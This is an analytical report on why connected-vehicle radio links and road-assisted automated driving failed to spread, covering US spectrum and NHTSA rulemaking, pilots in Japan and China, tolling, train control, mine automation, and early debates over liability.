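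Radio's main advantage over cameras and radar is at junctions. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, each at 15 metres per second, with a building on the corner between them. Four seconds before they would collide, each is 60 metres from the crossing, and they are about 85 metres apart. The building hides each car from the other's sensors, but they are well within radio range. NHTSA based its estimates on two warnings for such situations, one for drivers entering a junction and one for drivers turning left across oncoming traffic.

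A signed message can still be false. A car with a faulty satellite receiver, for example, would sign and send the wrong position. NHTSA therefore wanted a central security system to issue certificates to cars, collect reports of misbehaving devices and circulate a list of those to ignore. To protect privacy, messages would leave out the owner's name and the vehicle's identification number, and each car would keep changing its certificates. The links required no new lanes, but every carmaker would have to rely on a new institution.

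Roadside units use the same radio to send information to passing cars. In a release, the US radio regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave work-zone and road-condition warnings as examples, along with payments for tolls, petrol and fast food. A roadside unit can help the first equipped car that passes it, but a highway agency usually has to install it.

### The band reserved in 1999

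The law that replaced the 1991 act, signed in June 1998, required the FCC to consider, by the start of 2000, how much radio spectrum intelligent transportation needed. The FCC's *Dedicated Short Range Communications of Intelligent Transportation Services* (1999), adopted on 21 October, allocated 75 megahertz, from 5.850 to 5.925 gigahertz. Intelligent transportation shared the band with military radar and satellite uplinks. The FCC justified the band's width partly by evidence of a need for up to 32 kinds of exchange between cars and roads.

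The government had gone first by reserving a radio band, which was one way out of the two-sided adoption problem. But a reserved band is a weaker commitment than a finished lane, because a driver gains nothing from an empty channel. The FCC also had to wait for technical standards before setting the rules for licensing roadside units, and it did not adopt those rules until 2003. The chosen standard was dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi.

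### Why the first buyers gain so little

Suppose a share *p* of cars have radios and cars meet at random. Two cars can communicate only if both have radios, and the chance of that is *p*². Radar needs only one of the two cars to have it, so if the same share of cars have radar, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)².

| Share of cars equipped | Encounters in which both cars have radios | Encounters in which at least one car has radar |
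|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 70% | 49% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

For someone deciding whether to buy a radio, the relevant chance is *p*, because the buyer's own car will have one. At 10 percent adoption, the radio can help in one encounter in ten. Radar can help whenever it can detect the other car, whatever other people have bought.

The buyer also ignores the benefit to other drivers. Suppose a share *p* of cars have radios, and a warning is worth *b* to each driver when both cars have one. One more radio then brings its owner an average gain of *pb* per encounter and brings other drivers a further *pb*. NHTSA called this a network externality and used it to argue for a mandate. At 10 percent adoption, however, the combined gain is 0.2*b*, a tenth of what it would be if every car had a radio, so even a buyer who cared as much about other drivers' safety as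 their own might decide to wait.

A mandate for new cars removes the buyer's choice but still takes years to have much effect. NHTSA's cost figures imply sales of about 16 million vehicles a year, roughly 6 percent of the cars on American roads. If equipped cars replaced 6 percent of the fleet each year, 30 percent of cars would have radios after five years, and both cars would have them in 9 percent of encounters. That share would take nearly 12 years to reach half. New cars are driven more than old ones, so the real figures would rise somewhat faster.

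### Trials and pilots

The Department of Transportation and the University of Michigan began a trial in Ann Arbor in August 2012 with about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses. It showed that radios from different suppliers could exchange messages in ordinary traffic. NHTSA's advance notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2014), was the agency's first formal step towards requiring the radios.

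From 2015 the department funded three more pilots. New York City put radios in about 3,000 vehicles, most from the city's own fleets. Tampa tested warnings on downtown streets that cars share with streetcars, and Wyoming sent warnings about weather and crashes to trucks on Interstate 80.

The *p*² problem limited what such pilots could measure. New York has about 2 million registered vehicles, so the pilot's 3,000 were 0.15 percent of them. If they had mixed at random with the rest, about two encounters in a million would have been between equipped vehicles. The true rate was probably higher, because city vehicles spend more time on the road than most and often use the same streets. Even so, the pilot was far too small to show whether car-to-car warnings reduced crashes across the city. It was better suited to testing the equipment, drivers' reactions, and roadside warnings, which need only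 one equipped vehicle.

GAO, which had audited the automated highway program, reported on the obstacles to car-to-car links in 2013. It listed the security system, possible sharing of the radio band, drivers' responses to warnings, liability and privacy. Leaving the driver in control had not settled liability, which NHTSA still treated as needing attention in its 2017 proposal. In a 2015 report on roadside units, GAO added that many state and local agencies lacked the resources to install and maintain them. State officials had raised the same objection to automated highways.

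### The 2017 proposal

NHTSA published its proposal on 12 January 2017, eight days before a change of administration. Carmakers would have had two model years to prepare after a final rule, followed by a three-year phase-in. If the agency had issued the rule in 2019, every new car would have had to comply by 2023.

The agency estimated the costs and benefits for 2051, the thirtieth year of the requirement:

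| | Estimate for 2051 |
|---|---|
| Cost per new vehicle | $135 to $301 |
| Total annual cost | $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion |
| Crashes prevented | 424,901 to 594,569 |
| Lives saved | 955 to 1,321 |
| Value of benefits | $53 billion to $71 billion |

The range in cost depended mainly on whether a car needed one radio or two. The estimate amounts to 8 to 11 percent of the 5.5 million crashes that police recorded each year from 2010 to 2013, but only 3 to 4 percent of deaths.

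Even the lowest estimate of benefits was more than ten times the highest estimate of costs, but NHTSA expected benefits to be "quite low" in the first several years and cumulative benefits to exceed costs only between 2029 and 2032. Its cost estimates also left out the value of other uses of the radio band, which the agency planned to add later. This omission became important when the FCC considered those uses.

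The rule would have required cars to exchange messages but not to warn the driver, so its benefits also depended on carmakers adding the two junction warnings voluntarily. NHTSA assumed they would do so at the same pace as they had adopted other advanced safety equipment. That was plausible, since the warnings would cost very little once a car had the radio, but the rule would have imposed the cost of the radios without guaranteeing the benefits. The agency considered requiring the warnings too, but decided that the tests for them were not ready. It also rejected a milder rule that would have set standards only for cars whose makers chose to install radios, because it believed too few would do so.

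Automatic emergency braking relies on a car's own sensors, so it works even when no other car has it, and it needed no mandate. In March 2016, less than a year before the proposal, NHTSA announced that carmakers had voluntarily agreed to make it standard. All twenty that signed had met the pledge by 2023. NHTSA was dealing with much the same companies over both this braking equipment and the radio links.

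### The lost part of the band

The FCC voted on 18 November 2020 to take back the lower 45 megahertz of the band for Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, leaving 30 megahertz for transportation. Three commissioners approved and two concurred, according to the FCC (2020). Licence holders had to leave the lower part by 5 July 2022.

*Use of the 5.850-5.925 Band* (2024), in which the FCC rejected requests to reconsider its decision, explains why the agency opened part of the band to Wi-Fi. After 20 years, few radios were in use. Radar, lidar and cameras had taken over many of the functions planned for the band, such as emergency braking and warnings about merging vehicles. Wi-Fi could use the spectrum at once, and the FCC considered the promised transportation services too uncertain to justify reserving the whole band for them.

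State highway officials and ITS America, an association that promotes transportation technology, challenged the FCC's decision in court. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2022, ruling that the FCC had authority over the band, had considered the Department of Transportation's views as the 1998 law required, and could reasonably conclude that 30 megahertz was enough. The department had opposed the change, but the executive branch was defending it by the time of the ruling.

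The FCC was right that the band was nearly empty, but low use was weak evidence of a widely adopted system's value. The adoption arithmetic predicts that few people will buy radios without a mandate, even if a full network would save many lives. Low use was better evidence that the network would not form by itself. Regulators also had to justify keeping a public resource for a few users while others wanted it, a difficulty that planners of automated lanes had foreseen.

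The argument about substitutes was only partly convincing. The functions the FCC listed mostly involve vehicles that a sensor can detect directly, whereas NHTSA had based its estimates on crashes it thought such sensors could not prevent. Waymo's record at intersections has since weakened NHTSA's case, because it suggests that self-contained cars can avoid most such crashes. But Waymo's cars carry lidar and drive themselves, which is a much larger change than adding a $300 radio to a car with a human driver.

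NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023. In its notice in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, the agency cited the smaller band and the arrival of a rival radio technology. It still saw "tremendous promise" in the links and said the public comments supported that view. Among the 492 comments, most organisations favoured a mandate, while most individuals worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves.

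These reasons explain why the old proposal could no longer go ahead as written, but not why NHTSA issued no final rule between January 2017 and November 2020, while the whole band was still available. The loss of spectrum cannot have caused that delay, though uncertainty about the band may have contributed. The proposal discussed the possibility of sharing the band, and about 20 automotive organisations commented on it.

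### Changing the radio

The rival technology was cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), which adapts mobile-phone technology so that cars can communicate directly, without a phone mast. It cannot exchange messages with DSRC. The FCC's 2020 decision required transportation users to move to C-V2X, so early adopters of DSRC would have to replace their equipment.

Companies and states that wanted to start early had to ask the FCC for exemptions. Ford, Audi, Jaguar Land Rover, the transportation departments of Utah and Virginia, and nine equipment suppliers applied together in December 2021 (Federal Register, 2022). The FCC approved the request 16 months later, in April 2023. It adopted permanent rules on 20 November 2024 and published them on 13 December.

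Those rules, in the FCC's *Use of the 5.850–5.925 GHz Band* (2024), set limits on power and interference but did not choose a version of the new technology. Cellular standards come out in numbered releases. Autotalks, which makes chips for these links, told the FCC that Releases 14, 15 and 16 could not work with one another, and it wanted the rules to name specific releases. T-Mobile and the Institute of Transportation Engineers argued that naming releases would freeze the technology. The FCC agreed and said it expected the industry to make all equipment compatible.

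This leaves carmakers with part of the original coordination problem. The FCC has settled which family of radios to use but not which version, so a buyer still depends on companies agreeing on one. Leaving the version open is useful while the technology is changing quickly, but less useful to a carmaker deciding what to install in a vehicle that may be on the road for 15 years.

### The case for the links

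Supporters of the links blame policy for much of the failure. The AASHTO Journal's *FCC Opens 5.9 GHz Spectrum to Non-Transportation Use* reported that Shailen Bhatt, who led ITS America in 2020, said the FCC was ignoring experts and that its decision would "likely render the entire band useless for safety." A few weeks earlier, the leaders of the House transportation committee had asked GAO to study the effects on safety. GAO found in its 2022 report that uncertainty about the spectrum had become a significant obstacle to deploying the technology.

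Radio links can be useful even in cars that have cameras and radar. A radio message can confirm what a sensor has detected, which could reduce false alarms. It can also report that a driver has begun to brake before the car has slowed enough for radar to detect the change. NHTSA expected the combination of radio and sensors to help self-driving cars as well. Bosch, a large supplier of car parts, told the FCC that the band should remain open to platooning, and Shladover's simulations suggest that messages between cars could greatly increase throughput. Better detection and higher throughput both require other vehicles to have compatible radios.

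ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) called the 2024 rules "a critical step in enabling widespread deployment" because agencies and companies would no longer need temporary exemptions. The rules remove a legal obstacle, but they only permit people to use the new radio, whereas NHTSA's proposal would have made every new car part of the network.

### The position in December 2026

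The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) allows existing roadside units that use DSRC, the older radio, to operate until 14 December 2026, when the FCC will remove them from its licences. Since 11 February 2025, the FCC has accepted new registrations only for C-V2X.

The FCC gave owners of radios already in cars more flexibility on the deadline because it expected few of the radios to remain in use and those few to cause little interference. Utah's transportation department had said it could not switch its units off remotely and would replace all of them at night before the deadline.

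In February 2025, more than 25 years after reserving the band, the FCC counted 124 active licence holders nationwide. Of these, 82 had failed to confirm that they had left the lower part of the band by 2022. The FCC thought many of them probably either had no registered DSRC units there or had left in time without reporting it.

Utah could plan a complete replacement because it controlled the radios in its own vehicles and along its roads. A private driver who buys a C-V2X car in 2026 still depends on which radios other drivers and highway agencies install.

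## Shared road systems in Japan, Europe and China, and automation on closed sites

Governments in Europe, Japan and China also funded systems that link cars to roads, some with far larger budgets than the US program. None of these systems has yet led private owners to buy cars that need roadside equipment to drive themselves. However, shared equipment is now part of ordinary operations on toll roads, on American railways and in some mines and ports.

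### Prometheus, 1987 to 1995

Europe's Prometheus project had a budget of €749 million, at least eight times what the US government and the consortium had committed to automated highways by 1997. Carmakers led it under Eureka, an intergovernmental scheme for joint research, and more than 40 research institutes took part. Separate groups worked on computers in the car, radio communication between cars, and links between cars and the road, so the members never had to choose a single design.

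Participants in Prometheus showed the results in Paris in October 1994, including cooperative driving, automatic emergency braking, lane keeping, and cruise control that kept a distance from the car ahead. A carmaker could sell the last three on its own, and by 1999 Mercedes-Benz was selling cruise control with radar. Cooperative driving, which needed matching equipment from rival carmakers, stayed in test vehicles, and Prometheus left no permanent network of roadside equipment.

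Later European projects ran platoons without road equipment. In 2012 SARTRE, a project with European Commission funding, ran three cars behind a truck with a professional driver, at up to 90 kilometres an hour and no more than 6 metres apart. Close following saves fuel, and a freight company could solve the coordination problem by buying every truck in a platoon itself, but the trucks still had to be worth buying. Daimler stopped developing truck platoons in 2019 because the savings in its tests were smaller than it had expected.

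### Japan's road-assisted driving program

The Ministry of Construction sponsored Japan's program and could equip the road itself because it managed the national highways. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) took over the work in 2001. According to MLIT's *Section4 ITS deployment progress in Japan*, research began in fiscal 1989 and an association of 21 companies joined in September 1996. An MLIT timeline records a demonstration that same month, with warnings and automated cruising, on a new stretch of highway that had not yet opened. In 1997 the program published a three-stage plan: information for the driver, partial control of the car, and automated cruising.

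The program shared its funding with other work. In fiscal 1998, four ministries and the police agency together had about $460 million for all intelligent transportation, including $83 million for research.

Public use hardly went beyond the first stage. The ministry chose seven safety services and began joint tests of cars and roads in October 2000, followed by a four-day public demonstration, according to MLIT's *Section2 Advanced Road Traffic Services*. In a later trial at Sangubashi, a sharp curve on Tokyo's expressway, roadside sensors detected stopped traffic around the bend and warned approaching drivers. Liability needed attention even with drivers in control, and MLIT's *AHS(Advanced Cruise-Assist Highway System)*, a list of the program's papers, includes a 2003 study group on how to divide responsibility for accidents.

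By 2005 the program planned a "cooperative safety system". The ministry's research institute, NILIM, reported that information from the road could prevent about 90 percent of accidents in which drivers noticed a danger too late. That figure came from the program's own research and covers only one cause of accidents. The warnings were useful even to the first driver who received them.

### Expressway lanes for automated trucks

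Japan returned to roadside help for automated driving when freight companies began to run short of drivers. Adnkronos' *Japan Accelerates Self-Driving Truck Tests, Aiming for “Level 4”* cites a government forecast that trucking capacity will fall 34 percent short of demand in fiscal 2030. *Automated Trucks with Support from Road Infrastructure*, by Matsubara, Yamamoto and Nakagawa of the ministry's institute, argues that automated vehicles cannot yet replace drivers on real roads by themselves. This is especially hard for heavy trucks, which need a long distance to accelerate or change lanes.

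On 3 March 2025 the ministry began a trial on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, between Tokyo and Nagoya. Automated trucks have priority in the left lane from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. on weekdays. Other vehicles may still use it, so the operator did not have to close a lane. At the merging points, according to MLIT's *Road Bureau Initiatives*, laser sensors measure the position and speed of traffic on the main road, and a radio sends the data to the truck before its own sensors can detect that traffic. The truck then times its acceleration to fit a gap, and sign boards warn other drivers that it is joining.

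MLIT's 2026 review, *Infrastructure Cooperation with Automated Vehicles*, gives results but no cost. Without roadside data, a driver on the main road changed lanes to avoid the truck in 4 of 48 merges. In 20 merges where the truck used the data to adjust its timing, no driver did. This is weak evidence because the ministry picked those 20 from 74 merges with roadside support for having gone smoothly, and it defined a smooth merge as one that did not disturb other traffic. Even without that selection, 20 merges with no avoidance would have about an 18 percent chance of occurring if the data made no difference.

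The priority lane had no marked effect. The share of heavy vehicles using the left lane rose by no more than three percentage points in any hour of the night. MLIT attributes this partly to the small number of automated trucks. In one trial in early 2026, a single truck made two round trips between Tokyo and Osaka, according to Logistics Manager's *Autonomous trucking trial completed in Japan*. The company T2 has carried commercial freight in partly automated trucks since July 2025, but with drivers aboard.

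The case for roadside data is stronger for buses on city streets. Japan drives on the left, so a bus turning right has to cross oncoming traffic, and a large vehicle waiting opposite can hide other cars. In five cities, staff had to intervene on 63 of 435 trips without roadside data (14.5 percent) and on 22 of 558 with it (3.9 percent). A different mix of cities in the two groups could explain some of that difference, but probably not all.

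The bus trials also showed the risk of depending on someone else's equipment. In Shijonawate, faulty software caused a roadside sensor to signal to buses that a junction was clear when they should have stopped. Staff on board had to intervene several times, and the repair took about 19 days. MLIT found that local authorities had little experience of running such equipment and that nobody had clearly divided the work of maintaining it. The number of places testing roadside sensors fell from 22 in fiscal 2024 to 4 in fiscal 2026, as the ministry concentrated on routes close to regular service.

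Neither the truck lane nor the bus sensors had become a national network by late 2026. In June, MLIT's *Call for Participants in Expressway Road-Vehicle Cooperation Trials* (2026) invited companies to join a second expressway trial. It will use about 40 kilometres of the Tohoku Expressway, where trucks have about 200 metres to merge instead of 500, and it is open to trailers and passenger cars. Participants must provide their own vehicles and share the costs, so the trial will be a better test of whether they want support from the road infrastructure.

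### China's vehicle-road-cloud pilots

China's program is much larger. Five ministries launched it in January 2024, and the pilot period lasts until 2026, according to *V2X State of Play in China II* (2025), a report by 5GAA, an industry association that promotes the radio links. Twenty cities are taking part, most through local companies that build and run the equipment. Cameras and radar at a junction detect traffic, a roadside computer combines their data, and a city computing platform (the "cloud") passes information to cars by direct radio or over the mobile network.

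China's programme has no single budget. Liu, Qin and Ding (2024), in *In Depth*, an article for the business magazine Caixin, cite an industry estimate that central and local governments could invest more than 600 billion yuan ($84 billion) by the end of 2024. They also report that equipping one junction costs 500,000 yuan, or more than 1 million with software and maintenance. The pilot cities had installed about 60,000 devices by July 2026. Even at 1 million yuan each, those would have cost 60 billion yuan, so actual spending on roadside equipment was probably far below the estimate. Yicai Global's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* puts the cost of equipping the whole country's 5.4 million kilometres of road at 2.7 trillion yuan, or about 500,000 yuan a kilometre.

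Three sources describe actual use. *Ministry to Advance Vehicle-Road-Cloud Pilots* (Guo, 2026) reports figures from an industry ministry briefing, *Vehicle-Road-Cloud Industry Chain Takes Initial Shape* (Zhang, 2026) covers an October conference, and *China C-V2X* (TechInsights, 2026) is a market analysis.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Road with smart roadside equipment | About 32,000 km | July 2026 |
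| Devices in the 20 pilot cities | More than 60,000 | July 2026 |
| Vehicles served in the pilot cities | More than 100,000 | July 2026 |
| Mass-produced models with the direct radio | Fewer than 30 | Early 2026 |
| Vehicles with the direct radio | About 4% | 2025 |
| New passenger cars with combined steering and speed assistance | 70.5% | July 2026 |

The equipped roads are about 0.6 percent of the national network. The number of vehicles served is also small for a country that buys roughly 20 million new passenger cars a year. At that rate, people buy 100,000 cars with combined driver assistance, which relies on sensors in the car, in less than three days. Shanghai may account for much of the number served. In *2025 Vehicle-Road-Cloud Year-End Review* (Shiyuan, 2025), the head of the city's operating company said that its contracts with two companies already covered more than 100,000 vehicles.

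Carmakers have become more willing to take part. In late 2024 an industry official quoted by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2024) called their limited participation a critical gap. Twenty-two carmakers, including BYD, Xiaomi and Toyota, had joined the program's development effort by October 2026, and 21 models were in joint tests. But the first functions will reach drivers through apps and screens. The carmakers plan to connect roadside data to the driving system itself in 2027, so the cars in production do not yet depend on that data to drive.

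Joining a test also costs carmakers less than paying for a service. The Shanghai operator told Shiyuan that carmakers were reluctant to subscribe, while running a medium-sized pilot costs tens of millions of yuan a year. An official in Xiangyang said that differing standards made cars expensive to adapt, with little visible benefit. Carmakers also worry about liability because, as Liu and colleagues found, China has no clear rules for crashes in which a self-driving car was using roadside data.

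Roadside data may not be good enough for a car to rely on. A technical standard requires roadside systems to locate vehicles to within half a metre and detect at least 99 percent of objects. A system that meets it could still miss one object in a hundred, so a car would still need its own sensors. Yao Danya, a professor at Tsinghua University, told Shiyuan that weather and poor installation made real data less consistent, and that mobile networks could be too slow for direct control when many cars sent requests at once.

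Cities can benefit from connected roads even if carmakers don't take part. In Wuxi, the company leading the project says that connecting more than 4,000 signal-controlled junctions raised peak capacity by 17 percent. The company has an interest in reporting a large gain, but better traffic lights do help drivers of ordinary cars. As with RCA's roadside warning lights, though, the road's owner can stop at that improvement and never involve the carmakers.

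Some projects have not delivered even that. Shiyuan reports that several cities have slowed or paused their work, and an employee of a chip company told Caixin that some systems were switched on only for official inspections. Even so, government support continues. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that a plan for 2026 to 2030, published in September, calls for more research on connecting vehicles, and cities were still inviting bids in October. According to Huanqiu, an industry alliance had hoped that more than half of new cars would have cellular vehicle radios by the end of 2026. TechInsights expects about 25 percent by 2030, and only if the government tightens its requirements.

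### Tolls, trains and closed sites

Electronic tolling, automatic train braking and driverless machines in mines and ports all need equipment on both the vehicle and the route. They overcame the two-sided adoption problem in different ways:

| | Who controlled the equipment | Legal requirement | Benefit to the first adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic tolling | Toll operator chose the readers and tags; drivers chose whether to join | Usually none for cars | Immediate, at any equipped toll plaza |
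| Train braking | Railroads, for most track and locomotives | Yes, from 2008 | Small compared with the cost |
| Mines and ports | Site operator | None | Immediate, on one site |

In electronic tolling, a reader above the lane sends a radio signal to a tag in the car, the tag sends back an account number, and the operator charges the account. An operator can equip one lane and keep collecting cash in the others. The first driver with a tag saves time even if nobody else has one, and the operator spends less on staff. The tag is cheap and leaves the driver in control of the car.

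Several toll agencies in and around New York agreed on a common tag before the New York State Thruway introduced it, as E-ZPass, in 1993. A 2012 US law required toll roads on federally aided highways to make their systems work together by October 2016, but it set no penalty, and the deadline passed without a national system. Germany's satellite-based truck toll started 16 months late, in January 2005, and the government and the operating companies settled the resulting dispute in 2018 for about €3.2 billion.

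Japan began electronic tolling in 2001, and drivers now use it for more than 90 percent of expressway trips. Newer toll units can also receive traffic and safety information, so drivers who want one for tolling get the warning equipment too. The Tohoku truck trial is to use the same 5.8-gigahertz band.

Automatic train braking offered much less to the companies that had to install it. In September 2008 a commuter train and a freight train collided in Los Angeles, killing 25 people. Congress passed a law within weeks that required a system called positive train control. In the version most freight railroads use:

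1. A computer on the locomotive finds the train's position by satellite and compares it with a stored map of the track.
2. Radio messages tell the computer how far the train may go, what speed limits apply, and how the signals and switches are set.
3. The computer works out the distance the train needs to stop.
4. It warns the engineer and, if the engineer does not respond, applies the brakes.

The law covered main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic materials. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress moved it to 2018 and allowed two more years for railroads that met certain conditions, according to the regulator's background note, *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. Almost all took the extra time, and GAO found that problems with software and suppliers were delaying the final work. By June 2019 the system was running on 87 percent of the required miles, as the Federal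 Railroad Administration (2019) told a Senate committee. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that all 57,536 miles were in operation on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline and 12 years after the law.

A Congressional Research Service report, also called *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, gives an estimated cost of $14 billion, or about $240,000 per mile. The federal government contributed about $2 billion in loans and grants, mostly for commuter lines. The mandate succeeded even though the regulator, when it wrote the detailed rules in 2010, expected the costs to be about 20 times the safety benefits. NHTSA's proposal for car radios had looked like far better value, but the agency was free to drop it, whereas Congress had written the train requirement into law.

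The railroads were also fewer and easier to organise than motorists. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* reports that the mandate covered 41 railroads, seven of them large freight companies. The railroads still had to make their systems compatible, because trains from one railroad often run on another's track.

On a closed site, one company can decide how every vehicle is equipped. Komatsu's driverless trucks entered commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008. They navigate by satellite and follow routes from a central computer. The mine can also require every vehicle with a human driver to carry a transmitter, so all vehicles are equipped from the first day and the *p*² problem does not arise. The port of Rotterdam has used driverless container carriers, guided by equipment in the pavement, since 1993. Both operators can keep the public out, and both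 gain from longer working hours and lower labour costs.

Projects with a single owner can still run late and over budget. In 2012 the mining company Rio Tinto approved $518 million to automate its iron-ore trains in Western Australia by 2015. The project finished at the end of 2018 and cost $940 million. Rio Tinto could absorb the overrun because it owned the mines, the railway and the ore, and did not have to persuade anyone else to keep investing.

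Even magnetic guidance, which PATH demonstrated in San Diego, has carried paying passengers on a controlled route. In spring 2025 an automated bus to the Osaka world's fair followed magnetic markers and painted lines along a new road that only shuttle buses were using. It ran on 39 days and carried 1,764 people before a vehicle fault ended the service, according to Hankyu Bus (2026). The test was small, with two trips a day, but the operator did not have to wait for anyone else to buy a bus that could follow the markers.

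### What the comparison can show

These cases differ from automated highways in many ways besides ownership. Trains do not steer, toll tags do not control cars, and mines have no commuters. Choosing successful cases also leaves out single owners that tried automation and gave up, as Daimler did with platoons.

Comparisons within a country remove some of these differences. In Japan, electronic tolling and road-assisted driving used many of the same expressways, and the same ministry backed both. Nearly every regular user adopted electronic tolling, while automated cruising did not enter public service, so public control of the road cannot explain the difference. Tolling may have succeeded because it benefited even the first driver to use it, but it was also a far easier technical problem.

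China is a second test case. Its cities control their roads and have equipped thousands of junctions, but carmakers decide what their cars will use. Public ownership let the cities act before the carmakers, as some members of the US program had wanted. After more than two years, most carmakers are still testing.

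## Weighing liability, funding, coordination and ownership as causes

No automated highway entered regular public service in the United States. The usual explanations are fear of lawsuits, lack of money, the difficulty of getting many parties to act together, and the split between those who own roads and those who make cars. A fifth explanation is that sensors and computers improved until cars no longer needed help from the road. Comparing other projects helps test these explanations. For example, Chinese cities can equip their own junctions but depend on carmakers to use the data, whereas a mining company can equip both its roads and its trucks.

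A cause was decisive if removing it alone would probably have led to a working public system. If so, other projects should have stalled when they faced the same obstacle and gone ahead when they didn't. Because there are few projects to compare and they differ in many other ways, one clear exception to this pattern is more informative than several cases that fit it.

### How automation shifts liability

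After most American crashes, the injured person seeks compensation from a driver or the driver's insurer. The National Automated Highway System Consortium's *Joint Workshop on Liability Issues in Advanced Vehicle Control* (1997), the report of a two-day meeting in Washington, sets out three legal rules that matter for automation:

- Negligence covers drivers. The injured person must show that the driver owed a duty of care, failed in it and so caused a loss. If the injured person was careless too, the award shrinks or disappears.
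- Strict liability covers the makers and sellers of products. They must pay when a dangerous defect injures someone, even if they took all reasonable care.
- Sovereign immunity protects governments from many lawsuits. It may cover a highway agency's choice of design but not the way the agency runs and maintains the road.

When a computer drives, fewer crashes are caused by a driver's negligence. The driver becomes a passenger, so the car's maker can no longer argue that the driver was partly to blame. A highway agency that sends commands to cars is operating a system, which exposes it to more claims than designing a road does. Roberts (1997), in *Liability and ITS*, considered this shift the only fundamental difference in liability law between the new technology and existing cars and roads.

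The shift in liability can raise a maker's costs even if crashes become rarer. A paper handed out at the workshop cited an estimate that motorists' negligence accounts for 90 percent of accidents. Suppose crashes cost 1,000 per car each year, of which drivers pay 900 and makers and road owners pay 100. If automation prevents 80 percent of the cost, makers and road owners pay the remaining 200, twice as much as before. Their bill falls only if automation prevents more than 90 percent. But drivers save 900 a year, so makers and road owners could charge them the extra 100 and still leave drivers 800 better off. In this example, higher liability is a serious obstacle only if companies cannot predict it or pass it on.

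### The workshop of February 1997

The consortium held the workshop on 5 and 6 February 1997 with ITS America and the national association of state highway agencies. Earlier studies had taken liability seriously. *Tort Reform and "Smart" Highways* (1994), a report published in Virginia, attributed the slow development of automated roads and cars partly to fear of lawsuits. *Legal, Institutional and Societal Issues Related to the Deployment and Operation*, one of the department's early automated highway studies, predicted that these highways would face more legal and institutional obstacles than any other kind of intelligent transportation. In *Advanced Vehicle Control Systems* (1993), Roberts, Hightower and colleagues thought legislation could greatly reduce developers' legal risk, for example by overriding state law or limiting liability.

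Participants met first with others who shared their interests and then in mixed groups. Each person silently wrote down ideas before the group discussed and ranked them. The organisers published both the individual notes and the summaries.

Manufacturers wanted federal standards that would protect any company that met them. They also wanted national rules to replace those of 50 states, and a ban on using later design improvements as evidence that an earlier car was defective. They worried about owners who neglected repairs, and about who would pay if a supplier's part failed in their car.

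State agencies wanted to know who would own and control the system, and how far the owner's responsibility would extend. An official from Virginia feared lawsuits if staff without the right expertise had to run the equipment. Even ordinary reserved lanes could lead to lawsuits. Houston's transit authority reported that someone drove the wrong way into its carpool lanes within 90 days of their opening, and two people died. The trial focused on safer entrance technology that the authority had planned but not yet installed, and the judgments were the largest it had ever faced. An agency could therefore be liable for not installing equipment as well as for equipment that failed.

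The group of insurers and lawyers worried that the technology was too new to have standards and that small companies might be unable to buy insurance. A later mixed group noted that insurers base premiums on experience, and there was little experience with this technology. The insurers and lawyers discussed sharing the risk through insurance pools, and one participant suggested a per-mile charge. But the participant list includes only one insurance broker and no insurance company, so the workshop was a poor guide to what insurers would accept.

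The consortium's members had not agreed on what the liability issues were. They asked how a company's liability would change if more of the computing moved from the car to the road, and whether dedicated lanes would carry less legal risk than mixed traffic.

The mixed groups found two problems that affected everyone. First, each party wanted to limit its own liability, but the system could not go ahead unless somebody accepted much of it. Second, nobody could divide the liability until engineers had defined the system, and engineers could not define the system until they knew how liability would be divided.

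### How well the evidence supported the consortium's optimism

The workshop's summary concluded that liability would not by itself stop the development or early use of automated highways. Federal and state officials called it "not a showstopper". Manufacturers agreed but added "maybe some hindrances". Every group except the manufacturers thought competition was a bigger barrier to new technology than liability.

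The notes are less reassuring about liability. One mixed group expected it to strongly affect the system's design and timing, and thought the first automated highways might appear outside the United States. Another advised people to stress that liability was not a showstopper and to "abandon" the point that it could be one. This publicity advice illustrates the conflict between promotion and evaluation that the 1998 review criticised.

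A few months later, the consortium went further and concluded that many liability issues would resemble those of ordinary highways and cars. The Transportation Research Board committee argued instead that automation could "fundamentally alter tort liability" because the system's design and operation would affect safety more directly. Cheon, whose account of the program draws mainly on the 1998 review, called the consortium's conclusion highly conjectural because it rested on workshop discussions without serious review.

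The criticism was fair, although the consortium had some support. A lawyer from NHTSA had told the workshop that his agency saw nothing particularly unusual about liability for automated highways. Another speaker, the lawyer Stephen Roberts, said that court cases did not justify the fear of lawsuits. But no automated highway existed, so there could be no cases about one. Roberts also said that lawyers could not assess the risk until engineers told them how a system would work and how often it might fail. The workshop showed that the people present did not expect liability to stop the program, but not that the problems would be ordinary.

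Liability is also missing from the reasons the department gave for changing course in 1997. Officials cited weak support and the need for early benefits, while GAO listed liability among the questions the program had studied but not resolved. Liability may have contributed to the weak support, since carmakers and insurers had raised it, but nothing in the record suggests that settling it would have saved the program.

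The earlier history also suggests that strict liability was not the main obstacle. RCA's system had failed to spread beyond Nebraska by the early 1960s, before strict product liability became common in American courts.

### Promises, laws and verdicts since 2015

In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Mercedes-Benz later said it would take responsibility for crashes caused by Drive Pilot, which lets the driver look away in slow motorway traffic, if the driver used it properly. Mercedes began selling the system in Germany in 2022. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for damage when its cars parked themselves. Each company chose the conditions its promise covers, which limits the risk it accepted.

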